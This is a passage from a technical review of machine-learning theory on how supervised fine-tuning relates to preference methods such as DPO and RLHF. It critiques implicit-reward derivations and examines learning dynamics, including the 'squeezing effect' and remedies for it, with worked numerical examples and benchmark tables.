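With a small $\beta$ the cap makes no difference in this example, but it matters a great deal when the demonstration is rare. An answer with a base probability of one in a million would stop at 2.2% with $\beta=0.1$, even if the expert always gives it. This is the same figure as for an RLHF reward advantage of 1, and for the same reason. SFT would take it to 100%. (Working token by token, as Wang and colleagues do, should loosen the cap for long answers without removing it.)

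A simpler check raises the same doubt. Suppose the expert gives some answer 1% of the time and the model never does. The total variation may be as small as 0.01, but the SFT loss is infinite because it contains the logarithm of zero, so the SFT loss doesn't measure total variation.

The algebra that links SFT to a reward is still valid despite this objection, because it holds for the exact-agreement measure. The conclusion about the KL term also stands, but it was already clear from the formula for the SFT loss, which contains no reference model. The derivation does not show that SFT began as a penalised objective and then lost its penalty.

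Exact agreement implies that the order of the stages should matter, though Wang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The result of preference learning depends on the model it starts from, whereas ideal SFT reaches the expert's distribution from any starting model. Take the same two answers and suppose that comparisons give the second an advantage of 0.2 in reward, with $\beta=0.1$. SFT followed by preference learning leaves the first answer at 55%, a compromise between the two kinds of data. In the reverse order, preference learning lowers the first answer to 12% and SFT then raises it to 90%, so the comparisons have no effect on the final model. Real SFT stops long before exact agreement, so it should erase only part of the earlier training. When Wang and colleagues alternated the two methods, every return to SFT lowered the score, which is consistent with this account. Whether 55%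 is a better result than 90% depends on whether the comparisons deserve more trust than the demonstrations.

### Almost any model has an implicit reward

Even with a sound derivation, the claim that SFT learns an implicit reward would mean little. If the reward of an answer is defined as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, any model $\pi$ is optimal for its own reward, provided the reference model gives some probability to every answer $\pi$ can produce. Even a model with random noise added to its parameters would be optimal for some reward. Wang and colleagues describe SFT and DPO as searching the same "optimal policy-reward subspace", but under this definition that subspace contains practically every model, so every training method searches it.

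The phrase "implicit reward" can refer to more than one function. Jiang and colleagues present another way to write SFT as reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and receives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ when it reproduces the demonstration exactly, and zero otherwise. The gradient of this run equals the SFT gradient. As the probability of the demonstrated answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5, this reward falls from 10 to 2. The implicit reward of Wang and colleagues rises over the same interval, from 0 to 0.16 with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference probability of 0.1. Both descriptions are correct, but SFT can't be optimising both rewards in any interesting sense.

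A stronger claim is that the implicit reward after SFT ranks new answers roughly as people would. The evidence for this is mixed. Wang and colleagues computed the DPO loss on annotated pairs from AlpacaEval 2 during SFT, without training on them, and found that a lower loss was associated with a higher score. This is encouraging, but the pairs and the score came from the same benchmark.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) found almost no correlation between the rewards extracted from models trained only by maximum likelihood and standard measures of quality on the models' own outputs. The rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04 on summarisation, translation and mathematics. With a training method designed to extract a reward, and some of the model's own outputs mixed in, the correlation reached 0.65 on summaries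 and 0.43 on translations, but only 0.17 on mathematics.

The two papers calculate rewards differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Wulfmeier and colleagues add up scores that depend on the model's logits, its raw outputs before normalisation. Adding a constant to every logit at one position doesn't change the probabilities, so likelihood training doesn't constrain these constants, and they can outweigh the rest of the sum. Wang and colleagues compare an answer's probability with its probability under the base model, so these constants cancel.

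Another of their claims has the same problem. They argue that a model's logits after SFT estimate the future reward of each possible next token, up to a constant for each position, and they assume that these constants vary little. To test this, they split the worked solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps and had several models score each step from their logits. The rankings correlated positively between every pair of models, and almost perfectly among four copies of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on different quarters of one dataset. But the test shows only that the models agree, because it doesn't check the rankings against correct and incorrect solutions. Four copies of one base model would presumably agree about many properties of a text, including ones unrelated to whether the solution is going well.

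### The tests on Llama and Mistral

Wang and colleagues tested the theory's practical advice on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They ran SFT on UltraChat-200K, a set of synthetic conversations, then DPO on the UltraFeedback preference pairs with $\beta=0.01$. They lowered the SFT learning rate from the $2\times10^{-5}$ that many projects use to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral, and left the settings of the second stage unchanged. They also tried SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after both stages.

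| Model and second stage | Usual SFT rate (%) | Lower SFT rate (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 23.5 | 28.5 | 5.0 | 21% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.6 | 21.5 | 5.9 | 38% |

The paper advertises a relative gain of up to 25% and illustrates it with Mistral's rise from 15.6 to 21.5, but that rise is 38%. (Six points on Mistral's SimPO baseline of 24.1 would be 25%, so the figure may belong to a different comparison.)

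The gains after SFT alone were much smaller, from 5.8 to 6.3 for Llama and from 5.7 to 6.7 for Mistral. A developer who judged the SFT models by their own scores would have missed most of the benefit. But using the lower rate in the SFT stage also reduced the score of Mistral with SimPO from 22.6 to 14.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests.

The comparison is also confounded, because the baseline models were checkpoints released by the SimPO project, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the low-rate models themselves with other software. They evaluated all the models the same way, but the training runs may have differed in more than the learning rate. Running their own SFT at the usual rate would have removed this confound.

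If the lower rate did cause the gains, Wang and colleagues' explanation is that it substitutes for the missing KL term, because smaller steps keep the model closer to its base. But unlike a KL penalty, a lower rate doesn't change the SFT loss. Given enough steps, it would approach the same minimum as a moderately higher rate, so it keeps the model near its base only because training stops early. The lower rate might instead have reduced overfitting to the demonstrations, preserved more varied answers for the second stage to choose between, or simply suited these two datasets better. To distinguish these explanations, one could add an explicit KL penalty to SFT at the usual rate, or compare low-rate and high-rate models at equal distances from the base.

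### Losses that keep the reference model

The other remedy tests the theory more directly. Wang and colleagues replaced total variation with two other divergences, Pearson's $\chi^2$ and the squared Hellinger distance, whose conjugates aren't the identity. Write $z$ for the implicit reward of a demonstrated answer. The quantities to maximise are

$$\text{SFT: } z \qquad\quad \text{Pearson: } z-\tfrac14 z^2 \qquad\quad \text{Hellinger: } 1-\frac{1}{1+z}$$

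The slope of each loss shows how strongly it pushes up the answer's reward. For SFT, this push is constant however far the model has moved. For the Pearson loss it is $1-z/2$, which halves by $z=1$, reaches zero at $z=2$ and then turns negative. With $\beta=1$ and the $\log Z$ term ignored, $z=2$ means that the answer has become about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. For the Hellinger loss the push is $1/(1+z)^2$, which falls to a quarter at $z=1$ and a ninth at $z=2$ but never changes sign. The Pearson and Hellinger losses therefore both weaken the push as the answer becomes more likely relative to the reference model.

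The table compares them with ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate, again by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in percent.

| First-stage loss | Llama after first stage | Llama after DPO | Mistral after first stage | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Hellinger | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

On this measure, both alternatives scored lower than SFT after the first stage and higher after the second, for both models. We would expect this if the brake reduces imitation somewhat but leaves a better starting point for DPO. But the gains on Llama are only 0.7 and 0.2 points, and AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so they may be noise.

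Other benchmarks fit less well. Before DPO, Llama with the Hellinger loss scored 17.3 on Arena-Hard, against 3.3 for SFT, but the 17.3 is so far out of line with the model's other scores that it could be an error. Mistral with the Pearson loss also did slightly better than SFT on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench before DPO. After DPO, Llama with the Hellinger loss did worse than its SFT counterpart on Arena-Hard, at 19.9 against 21.1. MT-Bench scores with GPT-4 as the judge were lower after DPO for both alternative losses on both models, and Mistral with the Hellinger loss dropped from 7.0 to 6.0.

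The losses may also differ from the ones the theory implies. The general derivation subtracts $\beta\log Z$ from the objective. This term cancels for SFT, and the paper keeps it in the versions based on KL divergence, but the printed Pearson and Hellinger formulas omit it. The Hellinger conjugate is also valid only while the reward of a demonstrated answer stays above −1.

These results fit the view that staying near the base model during SFT helps DPO later. They don't show that the derivation is correct, because they don't depend on SFT being a form of total-variation matching. Staying near the base model would also be expected to help if SFT tends to overfit or to narrow the model's answers. The theory doesn't predict how large the gain should be, which of the two divergences should work better, or that Mistral should benefit more than Llama.

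### Earlier accounts of SFT as inverse reinforcement learning

Recovering a reward from an expert's behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) treated SFT this way before Wang and colleagues did, with a much shorter derivation that uses no conjugates. The KL divergence from the expert to the model is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi_E-\log\pi]$. The first term doesn't involve the model, so minimising the divergence means maximising the log-probability of the expert's answers, which is SFT.

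The choice of divergence matters when the model can't match the expert perfectly. Sun notes that this direction of the KL divergence is *mass-covering*, so the model has to give some probability to everything the expert does. The opposite direction, which averages over the model's own answers, is *mode-seeking*, and it lets the model concentrate on a few of the expert's answers and omit the rest. Sun suggests that the first suits tasks with definite answers and that the second may suit open-ended ones. Total variation would penalise the omission of rare answers only slightly, so the two accounts of SFT conflict. The SFT loss becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to one of the expert's answers, which supports Sun's account.

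In Sun's version, adding a KL penalty would change the result, so it would no longer match SFT. In the example with two answers, minimising the divergence from the expert to the model plus a penalty with $\beta=1$ gives the first answer a probability of about 71%, whereas SFT gives it 90%. Under this account, SFT is imitation whose objective never included a penalty.

Wulfmeier and colleagues, whose derivation Wang and colleagues adapted, reach a similar view by another route. They use a randomness bonus in place of the KL penalty and a $\chi^2$ divergence in place of total variation. Their loss for each token is

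$$-\log\pi \;+\; \lambda\,\big(v+\log\pi-\gamma v'\big)^2$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the model's estimates of future reward before and after the token, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The squared term ties each token's probability to the change in expected reward, so the model takes some account of where a token leads. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes this and leaves SFT. SFT is then the case that ignores the consequences of a choice for later tokens, which is a more specific diagnosis than a missing KL term.

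Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this diagnosis on models from 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and found small gains in accuracy over SFT and larger gains in the variety of answers. Variety might help a later preference stage, since labellers and reward models need different answers to compare, but the experiments did not include that stage.

### When a detour through a reward should help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO. The paper uses "two-stage" for the two steps within RLHF, which fits a reward model to human comparisons and then uses it to train the language model. DPO skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The extra step should not help, because the reward model learns only from the same comparisons, and answers sampled from the language model add no new human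 judgements.

Training through a reward model and training the language model directly on preferences provably lead to the same model under two conditions. The reward model must be able to express exactly the rewards that a language model can express implicitly, and every optimisation must be exact. If the objective includes a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the ideal solution. The two routes agree because maximum likelihood gives the same answer however the thing being fitted is written down.

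Another of their results links SFT itself to a preference method, more directly than the total-variation argument does. SPIN is a method that treats each demonstration as a chosen answer and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. In a version with a linear loss, the push away from the model's own samples averages to

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

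With a linear loss, the rejected answers cancel out on average, and the expected update is exactly that of SFT. DPO's loss is nonlinear and gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so its rejected answers don't cancel out and do affect the result.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two routes also agree in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same SFT checkpoint, comparisons and DPO loss for both routes. For the indirect route, they fitted a reward model, sampled 25 summaries for each post, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. The indirect route did clearly better, even with the same number of training steps, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate as they varied the amount of preference data. It could also improve a model already trained with ordinary DPO on the same comparisons.

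Several explanations for the gap did badly in further tests. One is that fresh samples make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the win rate. Another is that reward models benefit more than language models from diverse data. The evidence against this is more mixed. When all the comparisons came from the SFT model, the detour through a reward model only roughly matched ordinary DPO if it started from the SFT model, but it still improved a model already trained with DPO. A third explanation, argued by Song and colleagues, is that DPO controls the KL divergence poorly. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but the gap remained even though both sides of their comparison used the same regulariser.

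They favour the explanation that checking an output is simpler than producing one. Recognising a good summary may require a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Fitting a reward model first therefore picks out a simple reward, so reinforcement learning needs to consider only models that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all models. A reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, which is evidence that checking is simpler for this task.

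If this is right, the advantage should vanish when checking an output is no easier than producing one, and two experiments fit this prediction. With two-word summaries, the detour added at most about one percentage point. In the other experiment, the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, so a checker would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The detour added nothing there, although another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, which shows that the scores could still improve. Two-word summaries also differ from full ones in other ways, such as how much room they leave for improvement, and the paper reports only a failure to refute its hypothesis. This theory is still better tested than the one about total variation, because it predicted where the effect should disappear.

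The argument that SFT and DPO are alike because each pairs a model with a reward has a gap. The same correspondence between reward models and language models would make RLHF and DPO identical under exact optimisation, but with finite data their results differ because one of the two kinds of model is easier to learn. A proof that two stages search the same space is therefore weak evidence that they will learn the same things, and a weak reason to replace them with one stage.

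All these runs began from an SFT model, so they explain the structure of the second stage but not why the first is needed. But Swamy and colleagues say similar reasoning applies to demonstrations. If judging is easier than writing, learning a reward from demonstrations and then training on it should beat SFT on the same data.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) argues that a reward learned from demonstrations improves on plain SFT. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) compares several single-stage methods, including SFT on demonstrations and a form of DPO that uses the initial model's own samples as rejected answers, and finds that demonstrations alone are a promising basis for alignment. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trains a small classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's samples using a few features of the whole answer, then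 uses the classifier's output as the reward. The paper reports improvements both when starting from a base model without SFT and when starting from a model that had already been through SFT.

The gain on top of SFT is more informative because it suggests that demonstrations contain usable information that SFT misses and a simple reward can extract, as the theory of Swamy and colleagues would predict. It also weakens the case for the usual division, in which demonstrations are used for SFT and rewards come from comparisons. Demonstrations could also supply a reward in the second stage, and a separate imitation stage would be less necessary where the base model already produces good answers often enough.

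## Theory: how each training step shifts the model's probabilities

A theory of what each stage optimises describes where training would end if it reached the optimum. Real runs stop well short of that, and two runs with the same optimum can stop in different places. *Learning dynamics* is the study of how one training step on one example changes the model's probabilities elsewhere, and how these small changes add up. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a single equation that covers both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), so it is a natural starting point for an account of the two stages together.

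### One step on one example

Suppose the model takes a training step on prompt $x_u$ with answer $y_u$, and we want to know how its prediction changes for another prompt, $x_o$. For answers of a single token and a learning rate $\eta$, the change is

$$\Delta\log\pi_t(y\mid x_o) \;=\; -\,\eta\;\mathcal{A}_t(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}_t(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}_t(x_u,y_u)\;+\;O(\eta^2)$$

The last term is an error that shrinks quickly as the step gets smaller. The other terms are easiest to read from right to left.

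$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores, or logits, on the training example, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. $\mathcal{K}$, the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, measures how similar the two examples are for this network. It is large when the same parameters control the scores on both. $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the model's current probabilities and converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.9 and its score rises by 0.1, its log-probability rises by only about 0.01. The log-probability of every other answer falls by about 0.09, because the probabilities must sum to one.

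Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but it hardly changes the predictions for digits that look different.

In a language model, an "example" is a prompt together with the answer so far, and the equation sums over the tokens of the training answer. The two losses differ only in the second and third terms:

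| Term | Under SFT | Under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{A}$, current probabilities | Same for both | Same for both |
| $\mathcal{K}$, similarity | To the demonstration | To the chosen answer and, separately, to the rejected one |
| $\mathcal{G}$, push on the scores | $\pi - e_y$ | $\beta(1-a)(\pi-e_{y_w})$ for the chosen answer, and $\beta(1-a)(\pi-e_{y_l})$ with the sign reversed for the rejected one |

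Here $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the training token and 0 for every other token, and $a$ is $\sigma$ applied to the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. $a$ starts at ½ if the model begins as a copy of its reference, and approaches 1 as the model learns to separate the pair.

An SFT push fades as the demonstrated token becomes more likely, but the bracket does not shrink as a rejected token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.01, its strength is still 0.99, so DPO keeps pushing down a token that the model would almost never produce. Only the factor $1-a$ reduces this push, and it depends on the gap between the two answers, not on how unlikely the rejected answer already is.

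### What SFT does to answers it never trains on

To test the equation, Ren and Sutherland trained two small Qwen1.5 models and Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 examples from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. During training, they tracked the average log-probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, scrambled words, and answers to other questions.

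Under SFT, the chosen answers became steadily more likely. The rejected answers, the paraphrases and even unrelated English sentences typically rose a little in probability and then fell. The equation explains both the rise and the fall. Training on a demonstration raises the probability of similar text through the kernel term, while normalisation lowers the probability of everything else. As the model learns the demonstration, the first effect weakens and the second becomes stronger than it. Scrambled words fell from the start because they resemble the demonstrations too little to gain much through the kernel term. Under SFT on the rejected answers instead, paraphrases of the rejected answers held up better than paraphrases of the chosen ones, as the kernel term would suggest.

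By contrast, the probability of correct answers to *other* training questions kept rising throughout SFT, although the model never saw them paired with the question at hand. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers a question with phrases or facts it learned from another.

They also found that paraphrases that kept the original format but changed the meaning usually had a higher probability than those that kept the meaning but changed the format. They suggest that SFT may affect format more than meaning, which would support the common claim that SFT teaches form. But these probabilities may have already differed before training, so the comparison is weak evidence about what SFT changed.

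SFT on the chosen answers first slightly raises the probability of the rejected answers, then lowers it. The length of SFT therefore affects how likely the rejected answers are when DPO starts to reduce their probability.

### The squeezing effect

Under DPO, nearly every answer that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones and their paraphrases. Because probabilities must sum to one, other answers must have become more likely. Ren and Sutherland propose a mechanism they call the *squeezing effect*, which can be illustrated with a model that has only four possible answers.

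In this example, four answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. Only the model's final layer learns, so the kernel multiplies every score by the same number. A step of size 1 adds each answer's probability to its score, and also subtracts 1 from the rejected answer's score. The scores change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004. Dividing these by their sum, 1.756, gives the new probabilities: 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002.

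The second answer's probability fell from 0.20 to 0.139, although nothing in the training step directly lowered it. The rejected answer could lose at most 0.01, so more than nine-tenths of the top answer's gain came from the second and third answers. The table compares this step with two others of the same size.

| Answer | Before | Fourth pushed down | First pushed down | Fourth pushed down, second pushed up |
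|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| Second | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
| Third | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| Fourth | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

When the step pushes down the most likely answer instead, all the others gain. A formula for small steps shows what separates the two cases. If $p_-$ is the probability of the answer under pressure and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step, every other answer changes by

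$$\Delta\log p_i \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\Big(p_i + p_- - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. In the example it is about 0.54, so when training pushes down the fourth answer, only an answer with a probability above about 0.53 can gain. If all four answers had a probability of 0.25, the sum would be 0.25 and the other three would all gain equally. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model gives one answer a very high probability and the rejected answer is already unlikely.

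A step of size 1 is much larger than a typical DPO update. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor $\beta(1-a)$ alone starts at 0.05. But the small-step formula gives the same direction of change for the second and third answers, and a training run consists of many small steps.

Ren and Sutherland prove two of these facts for any such model. The answer being pushed down always loses probability, and the most likely of the other answers always gains some. They describe the rest as trends, which they confirmed in a small simulation with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, its probability moved to the other likely classes. When they pushed down a class with a probability of roughly $10^{-5}$, the top class ended up with almost all the probability, and even the next most likely classes fell sharply.

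To look for the missing probability in real DPO runs, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer, then added these up. Over eight passes of DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63. The log-probability of the chosen answers had risen more slowly under SFT, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, though, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

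### The other half of the DPO step

The squeezing example covers only the negative half of DPO. The last column of the table adds an equal push that raises the second answer, as DPO would if that answer were the chosen one. The two pushes then cancel for every answer except the two being pushed. The second answer's probability doubles, and the ratio between the first and third stays the same. In a single softmax, the complete DPO step therefore causes no squeezing.

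Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the interaction between the two halves to later work, which Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, covers. Suppose the chosen answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". While the preceding words are the same in both answers, the two pushes act on the same distribution and cancel in the way just described. Once the answers diverge, the positive push acts on what follows "I think" and the negative push on what follows "I don't". Nothing then directly offsets the squeezing in the rejected context, and a long answer contains many such positions.

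This explains how squeezing persists in long answers, but not why the *chosen* answer becomes less likely. A sharper distribution after "I don't" does not by itself change the probabilities of the words that follow "I think". The effect has to spread through shared parameters, which the kernel describes. According to the thesis, the spread depends on how severe the squeezing is, how similar the two contexts are and how confident the model is in the second context. The thesis gives no formula for the total effect on a whole answer.

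The measurements of top tokens suggest that such spreading happens. They track probabilities along the chosen answer, where the direct push favours the chosen word over its rivals. If the most likely words gained probability there while the chosen answer lost it, much of the gain must have come from training steps in other contexts.

The one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Their chosen and rejected tokens followed the same prompt, so in a model with fixed features the two halves would offset each other and the chosen token would have to gain probability. Instead, it became much less likely. In a real model all the layers can learn, so the kernel no longer treats every token alike. Razin and colleagues explain the drop by the similarity of the model's internal representations. Ren and Sutherland consider the two accounts compatible but say reconciling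 them needs more detailed analysis. At present, "squeezing" and "likelihood displacement" are best seen as overlapping explanations, not as two names for one proven mechanism.

The thesis also compares the two stages over many steps instead of one. A prompt such as "My favourite video game is" has many good continuations, and positive pushes from different demonstrations spread probability among them. Negative pushes on different bad continuations all move probability towards the same continuation, the one that is already most probable. By this reasoning, SFT on varied answers can keep the distribution broad, while DPO on equally varied rejected answers still narrows it.

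### How the first stage affects the second

SFT trains the model towards one answer per prompt, and in most preference datasets a person or another model wrote the rejected answers. A long SFT stage therefore tends to create both conditions for squeezing by concentrating the model's distribution and making the rejected answer very unlikely.

One can calculate the whole sequence in the model with four answers. It starts with equal probabilities, followed by some number of SFT steps of size 1 on the first answer and then one step that pushes down the fourth. The last two columns show results for the second answer, which neither stage trains on directly.

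| SFT steps | First answer after SFT | Second answer after SFT | Second answer after the push | Change from the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.297 | +19% |
| 3 | 0.745 | 0.085 | 0.052 | −39% |
| 10 | 0.921 | 0.026 | 0.011 | −57% |

The same push raises the second answer's probability before SFT but more than halves it after ten SFT steps. The stages therefore interact in a way that studying either loss alone could not reveal.

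Ren and Sutherland looked for this pattern in a language model by running DPO after zero, one and ten passes of SFT, with the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the SFT, the faster the tracked answers lost probability under DPO. The chosen answers may have fallen faster simply because ten passes overfitted the model to them, so that almost any further change to the parameters would make them less likely. But overfitting explains less well why answers that SFT never trained on also fell faster.

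The result also complicates the usual case for SFT, because squeezing alone would favour a short first stage or none. The benefits of SFT have to come from elsewhere, for example from making good answers common enough to find. A developer deciding how long to run SFT then has to weigh these benefits against squeezing, and the equation describes only the squeezing.

The importance of the trade-off should depend on where the rejected answers come from. If the model has just generated them, they are usually likely under the model, and lowering their probability resembles the case in the third numerical column of the first table, where every other answer gained probability. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason why on-policy DPO often beats off-policy DPO. They also note that proximal policy optimization (PPO) avoids strongly pushing down answers that are already unlikely. The same long SFT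 stage could therefore do more harm before off-policy DPO than before reinforcement learning.

### Training on the rejected answers first

If DPO's squeezing effect is strongest when rejected answers are unlikely, one remedy is to make those answers more likely beforehand. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then ran DPO as usual. This trains the model on answers it should later avoid, but the rejected answers in these datasets are often reasonable replies. DPO should also be able to make them less likely again, because it makes large updates on any pair that the model fails to separate.

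They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 of the Anthropic dialogues and two passes of SFT. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared the resulting models' answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model whose SFT used both answers over the one whose SFT used only the chosen answers.

| Passes of DPO after SFT | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Haiku (%) |
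|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The model that had trained on rejected answers was slightly worse before DPO but better afterward, most clearly after four passes. During training, the other tracked answers lost probability more slowly and the most likely tokens gained less, which also fits the explanation. This is the best evidence that squeezing matters in practice, because the researchers used the theory to derive an odd change to SFT, and that change improved the model after DPO. The implicit-reward account of SFT gives no obvious reason to expect this improvement.

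However, the test used only about 1,000 comparisons, too few to distinguish a 51.5% win rate from an even split. The two judges also disagree by almost 14 points after two passes. The researchers excluded degenerate answers, which they saw less often from the new method, so the comparison may understate its advantage.

Adding the rejected answers to the first stage also introduced a confound, because it doubled the number of SFT examples and, with the same number of passes, the amount of training. Some of the gain may come from seeing two different answers to each prompt, whatever their quality. A useful control would replace the rejected answers with a second set of good ones. If squeezing is the cause, this control should help less than adding the rejected answers did, because it would raise the probability of those answers only indirectly before DPO.

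### Curvature and a remedy in the second stage

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same simplified model with fixed features but describe squeezing through the curvature of the loss. They follow the *residual* $g$, the difference between the model's probabilities and the training label. For small steps it changes according to

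$$g_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta\,\mu\,H_t)\,g_t$$

where $H_t$ describes how sharply the loss curves as the scores change and $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, an ordinary step multiplies the residual by $1-\eta\mu\lambda$, which shrinks it. A push on a rejected answer acts like a step with a negative learning rate, so the residual grows instead, and it grows fastest where the curvature is greatest. With $|\eta|\mu=1$, it grows by 20% per step along a direction with curvature 0.2 and by only 2% along one with curvature 0.02.

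Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an existing training method that computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point, usually one where the loss is higher, so that training favours flat regions. Luo and colleagues show that SAM adds a $\lambda^2$ term to the multiplier. This term matters mainly where the curvature is high. For pushes on a rejected answer, shifting in the usual direction makes squeezing worse, and reversing the shift slows the growth. In the example, a correction of the right sign and unit size would reduce the 20% to 16% and leave the 2% almost unchanged.

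They checked this on a toy version of the two stages. They trained a three-class model on class 0 for ten passes, to imitate SFT, and then took negative steps on class 1. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability, while class 0 gained. Reversed SAM weakened the effect. For language models, they apply the shift only to the output layer, which adds very little computation. This raised the probability of the chosen answers in runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B and stopped the most likely tokens from gaining. They also report better DPO results on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

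Ren and Sutherland reduce squeezing by changing the SFT data, whereas Luo and colleagues keep SFT the same and change the optimiser used for DPO. If both methods work for the stated reason, running the stages in sequence doesn't have to cause squeezing. But the curvature account also starts from the distribution SFT produces. Its toy version of SFT makes one class dominant, and the theory doesn't describe how real demonstrations would do so.

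### When the favourite answer is a good one

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, repeated the measurements on code. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B on 2,500 examples, with one task about correctness and another about efficiency. As in the dialogue experiments, SFT made the chosen programs more likely and DPO made them less likely. Even when SFT came first, confidence in the chosen program fell during the DPO stage.

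Whether that is harmful depends on where the probability goes. For correctness, Yin and colleagues argue, the chosen program already passes its tests, so moving probability elsewhere has little benefit and may do harm. For efficiency, a faster program than the chosen one may exist, and if it happens to be the model's most probable program, squeezing improves the result. They therefore predict that SFT alone is enough when one can verify that a solution is the best possible, and that SFT followed by DPO is better for other tasks. They report that tests on six coding tasks support this.

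They describe the second case as DPO exploring for better solutions. That seems too generous, because DPO on fixed pairs generates no new programs, and squeezing favours outputs that were already probable. They do make clear that the result depends heavily on which answer is most probable at the end of SFT. Squeezing looks like successful preference learning when that answer is good, but the same equation and loss produce a worse model when it is bad.

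### What the equation leaves open

One can add up the equation over every step of both stages:

$$\log\pi_{\text{final}}-\log\pi_{\text{base}} \;\approx\; -\,\eta_1\!\!\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{SFT}}\!\mathcal{A}_t\mathcal{K}_t\mathcal{G}_t^{\text{SFT}} \;-\; \eta_2\!\!\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{DPO}}\!\mathcal{A}_t\mathcal{K}_t\mathcal{G}_t^{\text{DPO}}$$

Every term in the sum depends on the model at step $t$, so the sum can be evaluated only after running the training. It can explain the combined result of a finished run, but can't predict that result in advance. The small errors of order $\eta^2$ also accumulate over thousands of steps.

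With fixed features, the kernel never changes, so one can calculate each step from the last, as in the table of SFT steps. For a real model, Ren and Sutherland make a weaker assumption, that the *relative* influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. They confirmed this directly on handwritten digits after the first few dozen passes. Computing the kernel for language models required too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size and the average direction of its effect. Both looked stable in their SFT and DPO runs. A ranking of influences is enough to explain why the probabilities of paraphrases fall more slowly than those of scrambled text. Forecasting the final probabilities would require the actual influence values, which would have to stay predictable when training switches from one loss to the other.

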